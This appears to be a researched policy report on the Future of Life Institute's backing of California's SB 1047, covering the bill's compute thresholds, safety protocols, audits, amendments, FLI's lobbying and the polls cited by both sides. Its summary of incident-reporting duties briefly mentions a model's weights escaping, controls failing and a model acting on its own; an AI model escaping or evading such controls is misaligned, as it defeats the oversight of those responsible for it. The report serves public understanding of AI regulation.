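# The Future of Life Institute's support for California's SB 1047

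## The bill and the institute

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have required the companies that train such models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and answer to the state's Attorney General. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

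The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the bill. In 2024 it centred its United States policy work on SB 1047, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). A year earlier it had published an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The bill that reached Newsom was far milder than the pause the letter had called for, and in several respects milder than Wiener's original version.

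### Which models the bill covered

The bill's scope depended on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, includes Wiener's explanation of this choice. He argued that average performance rises predictably with compute, though performance on any single task is harder to forecast. The largest models of the time had used roughly 10^25 operations, and tests on them had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He thought ten times that amount, 10^26, was a prudent threshold for compulsory testing. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same figure for its reporting rules.

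The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) added a cost condition to the compute threshold. A "covered model" had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million, at average cloud-computing prices when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, also made a company a developer with the full set of duties, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

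From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The annual reset partly addressed an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, who had told the Senate committee that any compute threshold would be obsolete within a year. It did not address their other complaint, that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The bill would not have covered a model that cost $50 million to train, however capable it was. The March version had also covered models with performance similar to that of a 10^26 model, but the committee's staff found that test unclear, and it is not in the final text.

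The danger the bill aimed at was "critical harm", and the bar was high:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
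- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

For a harm to count under the bill, a model had to cause or "materially enable" it. A harm did not count if the model gave information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

### What a developer had to do

The duties began before training. A developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering, including by highly skilled and well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its own control. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded, so a company could still publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without building in a remote off switch.

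The main document the bill required was a safety and security protocol. It required the developer to explain in the protocol how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model by other people, and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol and review it every year. The public would have seen a version with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, but the Attorney General could have requested the full text.

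Once a model existed, the bill would have required its developer to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The limit on internal use would have applied even to models that were never released to the public.

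"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in negligence law, and the bill listed the factors a court should consider in applying it: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors alone, including the quality of the protocol, would have decided whether a company won or lost in court.

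Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use. From January 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An executive at the level of chief technology officer or above had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. An event counted as an incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Such events included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a serious failure of the controls around a model, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request.

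The bill also covered companies that rent out very large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to record who the customer was and how they paid, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model.

### Enforcement and whistleblowers

The Attorney General could sue over any violation and seek damages, legal costs and a court order to stop it. Large fines applied only from 2026, and only if a violation had caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. A developer whose only violation was an inadequate safety protocol would have faced a court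 order, and probably some legal bills, but not a large fine.

The bill's whistleblower protections were broader than the rest of it. Developers could not stop employees from going to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model was below the compute threshold and nobody had broken any law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

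The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance. A consortium would have drawn up plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the Legislature later funded the work.

### The bill's sponsors and its passage

*Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that in California a bill's sponsor is the person or group that brought a legislator the idea or the wording, and the legislator is called the "author". In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. A California sponsor does substantial work, and *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023) describes the sponsor and its lobbyist as in effect an extension of the legislator's own office. An ordinary supporter need only put its backing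 on record.

SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI; Encode Justice, a youth network campaigning on AI policy; and Economic Security California Action, which emphasized the public benefits of CalCompute when Wiener announced the bill. FLI was one of many supporters that did not co-sponsor the bill, and it wrote to legislators proposing its own changes.

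The bill was amended ten times. The main dates below come from the action history in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 5 and 20 June, 3 July | Assembly amends it | |
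| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amends it again | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The March version of the bill required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not rule them out, it had to put safeguards in place, and it could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out how amendments had changed the bill by June. The committee removed the exemption for developers who could rule out danger in advance. It wanted every developer, from 2028, to be certified before release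 by an auditor accredited by a proposed state Frontier Model Division, which would also have reviewed developers' filings.

Most of these provisions were gone by the end of August. The final text has no Frontier Model Division and no penalty of perjury. Its audit requirement starts two years earlier, but developers no longer need an audit before releasing a model. It requires reasonable care instead of the June version's "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Opposition in the Senate still grew, from one vote against the bill in May to nine in August.

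### The Future of Life Institute

FLI dates its founding to May 2014, when it held a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Volunteers ran it at first. Its stated purpose is to guide powerful new technologies toward doing good and away from catastrophe. It has campaigned on AI, nuclear weapons and weapons that choose their own targets. During the fight over SB 1047, Max Tegmark was its president and Anthony Aguirre its executive director. Both sat on its five-member board with Jaan Tallinn, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark.

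The institute already had some standing in Sacramento. In 2017 it held a conference of researchers at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for the development of AI. The Legislature endorsed them in August 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* and the Senate Judiciary Committee's account of the background to SB 1047 both mention the vote.

Much of FLI's funding has come from Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Musk paid for FLI's first grant programme in AI safety shortly after the institute opened. In 2021 Buterin gave it cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million. Part of that gift serves as an endowment, and FLI relies largely on it. In 2024 FLI spent $17.4 million and took in about $85,000.

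About $5.3 million of FLI's 2024 spending went to policy research, outreach and advocacy in the United States, in Europe and at international meetings. FLI did not publish a separate figure for SB 1047. That year it also gave $250,000 to Encode, the co-sponsor formerly called Encode Justice, as general support rather than for any one bill.

In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and says that he has no role in its decisions. It also says that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build AI that matches humans in all areas. If so, no developer likely to fall under SB 1047 was funding FLI's advocacy. The endowment also meant that FLI had no pressing need to please new donors.

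### From the pause letter to SB 1047

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the letter that made it well known in AI policy. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

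When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered SB 1047, its staff quoted the central passages of the letter as evidence that experts saw grave risks in unregulated AI. The staff named Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the signatories.

FLI's 2023 letter listed measures that governments should adopt in any case, including oversight of large pools of computing power, a system of auditing, and liability for harm. SB 1047 had a version of each of these three.

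The final bill did not include a pause, though. Companies could train models of any size, but had to take precautions above a compute threshold. FLI had drawn its line at GPT-4, but Wiener set his at about ten times the compute of the largest models then in existence, so a company could have trained well past GPT-4 before the bill applied to it.

SB 1047 did not require developers to obtain a licence, although FLI and Encode Justice had argued for licensing in a joint letter of October 2023. No official had to approve a model before training or release. The Assembly privacy committee wrote in June 2024 that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime" and no ban above a compute threshold. That description fit the August text better, which no longer required an auditor's certificate. The closest thing to a ban was the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk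 of critical harm. The developer made the first judgement about that risk, and the Attorney General could challenge it in court.

The bill also placed the burden of proof differently. The letter would have required a developer to show that its system was safe before going ahead, whereas the bill would have let it proceed unless the risk was unreasonable. FLI still held the stricter view when it backed the bill. In June 2024, with SB 1047 before the Assembly, it issued a new statement of its position on AI that covered, among other subjects, pausing advanced systems.

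## What FLI asked the Legislature to change

FLI wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee in support of SB 1047 before the hearing on 2 April 2024. It also asked Wiener for four changes that would each have made the bill stricter. The committee's staff quoted the requests at length in their analysis. The Legislature later adopted most of one request, for compulsory outside audits, but kept the $500 million damage threshold that FLI wanted to remove.

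| FLI's request | March bill | June committee text | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | $500 million of damage | $500 million of damage or mass casualties | $500 million of damage or mass casualties |
| Count property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mass casualties only | Mass casualties only | Mass casualties only |
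| Let the state audit developers, or require audits by certified outsiders | Outside audits "as appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Yearly independent audit, from 2026 |
| Limit the role of private donors in CalCompute | Donations allowed | Donations allowed | A plan for the cluster, if the Legislature funded it |

### Which harms should count

Under the March bill, a model's ability to help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or to commit crimes on its own, counted as hazardous only if the damage could reach $500 million. FLI called this figure "remarkably high" and argued that developers would struggle to assess it in early testing. Developers can test whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in a power company's software, but they can't easily estimate the cost of the resulting blackout, which depends on the target, the length of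 the outage and how fast engineers respond. FLI asked Wiener to remove the figure because it wanted developers to assess and reduce the risk whatever the likely cost of an attack.

For consistency, FLI asked Wiener to count property damage in the weapons clause, as the bill already did for cyberattacks and crimes. Without that change, a radiological device that closed a port for years but killed few people would have fallen outside the clause. Lawyers could have argued that the bill's catch-all for threats of comparable severity applied, but a developer writing a test plan would have had to guess.

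For example, a model might be able to help attackers shut down a regional power grid, causing $300 million of damage but no mass casualties. The March bill's damage threshold was $500 million, so a developer that could rule out worse harm than this might have certified the model as free of hazardous capabilities and avoided most of the safeguards. The developer would still have had to allow a safety margin, because the bill denied certification to models that might "come close" to a hazardous capability, and nobody had defined whether $300 million was close to $500 million. Under FLI's wording, the developer could not have certified the model. It would have had to put the safeguards in place and could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk of such an attack remained.

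By August the Legislature had removed the certification route, so this developer would have had to write a safety protocol and test the model in any case. The threshold still mattered for the ban on releasing dangerous models, because a $300 million cyberattack without mass casualties did not meet the definition of critical harm. Under the June text, damage from related incidents counted together, so two $300 million attacks in one campaign would have passed the threshold.

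FLI was right that early tests are a poor way to establish a dollar figure, and any figure lower than $500 million would have had the same fault. But FLI suggested no figure at all, so a bill about catastrophes would have covered much smaller harms, such as an attack on critical infrastructure that did $50,000 of damage. In March, the bill also required that a harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, which would have limited this effect. The Assembly privacy committee removed that condition in June because it could produce odd results. Its staff gave the example of a robot on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee instead exempted harms that came from publicly accessible information. After that change, dropping the $500 million threshold would have left the word "unreasonable"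 as the main limit on the release ban for cyberattacks.

Neither committee explained why the figure stayed. But the Assembly staff relied on the high threshold to defend the bill against the charge that it was onerous. They wrote that the bill would prohibit the use of models only in extreme cases, and called this the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. Dropping the threshold would have weakened that defence.

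The Assembly committee made mass casualties an alternative test for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, so an attack that killed many people but did little financial damage would now count. The committee also narrowed the clause on autonomous conduct to acts that would be serious or violent felonies if a person committed them. The weapons clause still had only the mass-casualty test, so the inconsistency FLI had pointed out remained.

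Nathan Calvin summarised Wiener's August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors. He listed no change to the damage figure and no addition of property damage to the weapons clause, and the final text contains neither change.

### Who should check the developers

The March bill would have required developers to make sure they followed their own safety protocols, including by "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". In practice, developers would have decided when an outside audit was appropriate. FLI argued that a company's other motives could compromise its assessment of its own safety work, and that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It suggested to Wiener that the bill either give the proposed Frontier Model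 Division the power to audit developers or require independent audits by firms the division had certified.

The Senate staff suggested that Wiener consider audits by the government or by accredited outside auditors, and presented FLI's proposal as a way to arrange them. They added that independent audits "may be critical" because the oversight would be so technical. They also wanted the state to build up the division's resources.

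In June the Assembly privacy committee added mandatory audits to a previously optional accreditation scheme, a change close to FLI's second option. The committee approved the amended bill 8–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

The duty changed twice more. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the Legislature's digests of successive versions of the bill. The July digest describes a yearly independent audit, still starting in 2028, and in August the start date moved up to 2026. With the Frontier Model Division gone, as Calvin explained, the Government Operations Agency would issue binding rules for auditors, whereas the division could only have issued guidance. The Attorney General could seek penalties from auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations.

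FLI therefore got the main change it wanted, that a developer could not be the only judge of its own compliance, but it did not get state audits or state certification of auditors. Each developer would have hired its own auditor, which would have given the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy. FLI's second option had the same weakness, though state certification might have reduced it.

Neither the Assembly committee nor Calvin credited FLI with the audit requirement. The Assembly staff presented it as a committee amendment to the accreditation scheme already in the bill. They did know the Senate analysis, which included FLI's proposal, because they quoted several pages of it. FLI's letter could plausibly have helped, but the idea did not start there, since Wiener's March bill already mentioned outside audits and accreditation.

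### Private money in CalCompute

The March bill let the California Department of Technology accept private donations to build CalCompute. FLI accepted that public money might be short, but worried that the donors would probably be the same large companies the bill regulated. Relying on them, it said, could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. FLI asked Wiener to set clear limits on who could donate and how much say donors would have, and to prioritize public funds where possible.

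The concern had a basis in the March bill, which also put the Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. The same department would have reviewed developers' safety certifications and accepted donations that could have come from those developers. The Senate staff shared the concern and suggested that Wiener add transparency and accountability measures to keep the larger industry from co-opting the project. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute.

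In June, the Assembly committee kept the donation clause but moved the Frontier Model Division out of the department and placed it under a new board. The committee said the board would keep the division's work fair and free of bias, and did not mention donors. The move still separated the regulator from the body that would receive the donations.

The CalCompute project shrank in August. Calvin described it as moving to the University of California, and the final bill kept only a plan for the cluster, due by January 2026 according to the Legislature's digest, as reproduced by CalMatters. The planning depended on state funding, so public money would have had to come first, at least at that stage, which partly met FLI's preference. Neither Calvin's list nor the digest includes a limit on donors.

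### Industry's opposite complaint

While FLI asked for more, trade groups argued that developers could not do what the bill already required. The day after the April hearing, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible". Its coalition had told the Senate committee that the bill required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it, when they could only find out by training it. It also objected to a duty to follow all relevant guidance, including industry best practices, because it was unclear what would qualify. The coalition wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work on standards. The Chamber of Progress called the certification duties "hopelessly unworkable" and said that the dangers they were meant to address had no basis in reality.

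The Senate staff rejected the argument about the trap. The bill required developers only to decide whether they could rule out danger, and the staff expected most to decide they could not and to train with safeguards in place. The staff also noted that seven leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House on similar testing and security measures. They answered the claim that the dangers were imaginary by citing warnings from the industry's own leaders and statements in favour of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

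FLI conceded that the guidance clause was "arguably overly vague" and that the bill's frequent use of reasonableness as a standard raised concerns about interpretation. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

The committee's staff could agree with FLI about oversight and with industry about clarity because an auditor cannot check compliance with a rule that nobody can state precisely. FLI's objection to the $500 million threshold was also partly about workability. Like CalChamber, FLI doubted that developers could make the judgements the bill required at an early stage. FLI proposed removing the threshold so that developers would not have to estimate damage, while CalChamber wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

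In June the Assembly staff accepted CalChamber's account of the trap, which the Senate staff had rejected. Their solution was to remove the exemption for everyone, which was not what CalChamber wanted. In August Wiener made a change more favorable to industry, letting developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. Calvin attributed the August amendments as a whole to conversations with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders. He said one amendment, the removal of price-transparency rules, came from feedback from startups and larger companies, and he did not mention FLI.

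### FLI's place on the record

Organisations could say more in a letter than at a hearing. In April the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee allowed each side two main witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Other supporters could give only their name, affiliation and position. The Assembly privacy committee set similar limits in June, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The two committees' written analyses do not name the witnesses or report what supporters spent on lobbying.

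The April analysis lists FLI among 38 supporters, not counting the three co-sponsors. FLI registered plain support even though it wanted amendments. By June, Oakland Privacy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had instead registered as "support if amended". That position gives a legislator a reason to negotiate, whereas Wiener already had FLI's support.

FLI and four other April supporters are missing from the Assembly privacy committee's 18 June list of supporters. The other four are the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity, Imbue and a district council of the Iron Workers union. The list has three new names, including the California council of the Service Employees International Union. The Future Society, which the staff singled out as a supporter, is a separate organisation from FLI. Over the same period, the list of outright opponents grew from nine organisations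 to 19.

The committee gave no reason for the missing names. FLI's absence from one list does not mean it had withdrawn its support, and it was still publicly arguing for the bill in August.

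## FLI's public campaign and its part in the coalition

FLI had asked the Senate committee for a stricter bill in April, but in public it defended SB 1047 as it stood and did not repeat those requests. FLI published its campaign pieces from July to September 2024, aiming them first at voters and the press, then at its own subscribers, and finally at Newsom.

### From voters to the governor

On 23 July, with the bill in the Assembly, FLI released a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI. In *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), FLI reported that 59 per cent of California voters supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it. Among respondents in the tech industry, 64 per cent supported it. In the release, Aguirre accused opponents of a "massive, ongoing disinformation effort" led by people and companies with a financial interest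 in avoiding regulation.

On 20 August, FLI's outreach team published *SB 1047: What You Need to Know* (2024), an explainer that answers nine questions for general readers, from which models the bill covered to what penalties developers could face. FLI later told subscribers that the document dispelled myths about the bill. But the explainer quotes no opponents and identifies no false claims, so only readers who already knew the myths could tell that FLI was answering them.

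At the end of August, after the Legislature had passed the bill, FLI sent *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk* to its more than 43,000 newsletter subscribers. The newsletter mostly summarised other people's support: a letter from four prominent academics, an article by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, endorsements from Musk and the Los Angeles Times editorial board, and a qualified letter from the AI company Anthropic. FLI criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill after calling for regulation. It also noted that the news site Semafor had quoted Aguirre in a newsletter about the bill, and that Tegmark had discussed the bill and the risks of AI on the show Rich on Tech.

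FLI prepared a one-page advertisement addressed to Newsom. It said that the world looked to California for groundbreaking AI and that he could help make it safe, and it closed with "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047 today." FLI identified itself as the payer, but its file of the advertisement gives no date, publication or price. The request for a signature suggests September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk. The file does not prove that the advertisement was printed, and neither the August nor the September newsletter mentions it, although FLI used both to report things as small as a quotation in Semafor.

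In the last days before the veto, FLI sent its subscribers a call to action and Aguirre published an op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers. FLI mentioned both in its next newsletter, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*, and thanked the readers who had responded, but didn't say how many had or what it had asked them to do. Aguirre also spoke to the Associated Press that month about the need for rules like those in SB 1047, and defended the use of compute thresholds.

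FLI did not publish how much it spent supporting SB 1047. It has since been more open about its advertising spending. In February 2026 it launched a campaign for AI regulation in several American states. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) put the cost at $8 million, while FLI announced an initial six- to seven-figure sum for each state (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

### Safety rules as protection for innovation

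Opponents warned that the bill would stifle innovation and drive AI companies out of California. FLI replied that a disaster would hurt the industry far more than the bill would. In an op-ed quoted in FLI's newsletter, Aguirre wrote that with any transformative technology "the risks imperil the benefits". After the veto, Aguirre's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) warned more bluntly of an AI disaster "which could shutter the industry".

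The argument depends on three claims. The first is that without binding rules, some company is likely to release a model that causes or enables a catastrophe. The second is that the public and governments would then restrict the whole industry, including careful companies. The third is that the bill would have made such a catastrophe less likely at a modest cost. If all three are true, even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to want the rules. It would gain from testing less carefully, but the backlash would hurt it if a competitor did the same and caused a disaster.

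FLI offered little evidence for these claims in its campaign. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave somewhat more in a letter that FLI promoted, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They argued that basic safety checks would give the public the confidence that AI companies need to succeed. They pointed out that industry and governments had worked together to make aircraft and medicines safe, and gave Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let a company regulate itself. The Boeing example supports a weaker claim than Aguirre's, because the failures were terrible for passengers and expensive for Boeing but did not shut down commercial aviation.

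This argument was also hard to reconcile with another FLI made just as often, that the bill only held companies to safety testing they had already promised to do. If companies were keeping their promises, the veto could not have increased the danger "massively", as Aguirre claimed. Both arguments can be true only if companies would abandon their promises under pressure. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told the journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in The American Prospect, that this was likely. The researcher expected voluntary commitments to work until companies came close to human-level AI, when competition would override them. FLI's case would have been stronger if it had made this point central to its campaign.

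Opponents' claim that companies would leave California was also weak, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could have avoided the bill only by giving up its customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

### How accurate the explainer was

FLI's explainer described the 19 August version of the bill, which the Assembly amended again three days later. The explainer matches the bill that reached Newsom on most points, but its main omissions and errors make the bill look milder than it was.

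FLI told readers that developers would face no civil penalties unless a violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This was true of the bill's large fines, but FLI did not say how large they could be and left out the damages and legal costs that the Attorney General could also seek. It correctly explained that a court could order a developer to fix a dangerous fault before any harm occurred. On this point FLI was more accurate than *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an independent commentary that Brookings published two days before the veto. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but the final text allowed a suit over any violation.

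FLI was right that SB 1047 did not require a developer to be able to shut down copies of a model outside its control. But it slightly overstated this by writing that most open-source models were therefore exempt from the shutdown rule, which still applied to the training run and the developer's own copies.

FLI's explainer is least adequate on open models. It described the thresholds for fine-tuning correctly and mentioned the exemption relevant to open-source developers, but omitted the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For developers who publish their weights, that ban was likely to cause more trouble than any other rule, including the shutdown rule, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards and users can strip out the safeguards. Brookings noted that committed individuals could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time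 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. It concluded that the bill would make open release harder if a jury considered it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, though existing negligence law might have the same effect.

One of FLI's smaller errors was to write that the Board of Frontier Models would advise the state agency, when the final bill gave the board the power to approve the agency's regulations. FLI also wrote as if $500 million of damage were enough for any kind of critical harm. The weapons clause still had the gap that FLI had asked Wiener in April to close. FLI did correctly define a covered model as one that met both the compute and cost thresholds. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, wrongly presented the two thresholds as alternatives.

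### Whether opponents misdescribed the bill

In its August newsletter FLI complained that much of the opposition relied on "misleading and even inaccurate information". Brookings reached a similar conclusion, and identified four subjects on which opponents had misrepresented the bill:

- **How sure developers had to be.** Critics said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called this "virtually impossible". The bill at that time asked for "reasonable assurance", and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.
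- **Perjury.** Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. In California a person commits perjury only by stating something they know to be false.
- **Shutdown.** Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, said that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control a model after releasing it.
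- **Who was covered.** Li warned about the effect on "budding coders", and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill covered fine-tuning whatever the cost. In fact, only very expensive models came under the bill.

Brookings was less sure about Li's claim than about the others. One part of the June text limited the shutdown rule to copies that the developer controlled, but another part applied it to "a covered model" with no such limit. Wiener's final amendments removed the ambiguity. Brookings also found faults in earlier drafts. Under the May version, a company could have altered another developer's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. Some critics also worried that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause.

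Some supporters also took the objections seriously. In the Los Angeles Times (2024), Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, urged Newsom to sign the bill but wrote that the objections "are not frivolous" and that the bill probably needed further amendment. Those objections concerned the rigid definition of covered models, the developer's responsibility for what others do with a model, and the burden on startups.

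The evidence therefore supports FLI's complaint about misleading claims, but not Aguirre's stronger charge of disinformation, which implies that opponents knew their claims were false. Lovely showed that some opponents had money at stake, since Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both invested in OpenAI, which opposed the bill. But this does not prove that they lied, and Brookings did not examine motives.

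Supporters also made mistakes. FLI recommended the pro-bill campaign site SafeSecureAI to its readers. The site's main page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, mixes provisions from several drafts of the bill. It includes both the $100 million condition and the price-transparency rules that Wiener dropped in August.

In July Aguirre had said that the poll FLI released showed how little effect the disinformation was having. That may have been true of voters, but Brookings thought misrepresentation had probably helped to remove the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard, and that its replacement, "reasonable care", would likely lead to less rigorous safety work.

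### The polls

In August FLI told subscribers that 77 per cent of the California public supported the bill's rules, and after the veto it claimed that 80 per cent of the public nationwide had supported the bill. FLI did not mention that groups behind the bill had paid for both polls. According to Lovely, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm commissioned the first, whose results are in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The second figure comes from Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Both polls sampled voters, not the whole public.

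Three other polls allow a comparison. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) is the one FLI released in July. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a hostile poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, which Rosenblatt (2024) conducted for the firm Bold Decision. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports on questions that the institute wrote with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI.

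| Interviews in 2024 | Who commissioned or promoted it | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Co-sponsor | 800 likely California voters | 77% | Not given |
| 9 July | Pro-regulation think tank | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| 11–13 September | Co-sponsor | 1,136 registered US voters | 80% | Not given |
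| 13–14 September | Pro-regulation think tank and a sceptic | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

The wording explains much of the difference. In the May poll, interviewers described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid. They mentioned no costs or opposing arguments. The 77 per cent figure is good evidence that voters liked the idea of safety testing, but weaker evidence that they would have supported the bill after hearing the case against it. Economic Security Project Action announced the 80 per cent figure without giving the question's wording.

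The Chamber's poll was much worse. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following orders from "state bureaucrats". The bill would not have applied to a startup that spent less than the cost thresholds on a model. A Chamber spokesperson told Lovely that the question used language from the bill. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

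The poll that Ball helped to write is the best guide to public opinion on the bill. Respondents read that the bill required safety protocols and audits and would create a new state board. They also read that opponents feared it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Even so, 62 per cent supported it. The lead narrowed to 54 per cent to 28 when respondents considered fuller arguments from both sides, and to 48 per cent to 33 when they heard which public figures were on each side. FLI could have cited the 62 per cent figure in its September newsletter and still claimed a large majority, but it used the 80 per cent figure instead.

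Support was also not very intense. In the July poll, 38 per cent of respondents did not know whether their legislators should vote for the bill, and 47 per cent said a legislator's support for it would not affect their own vote. A politician could reasonably have concluded that opposing SB 1047 carried little electoral risk.

### Who did what in the coalition

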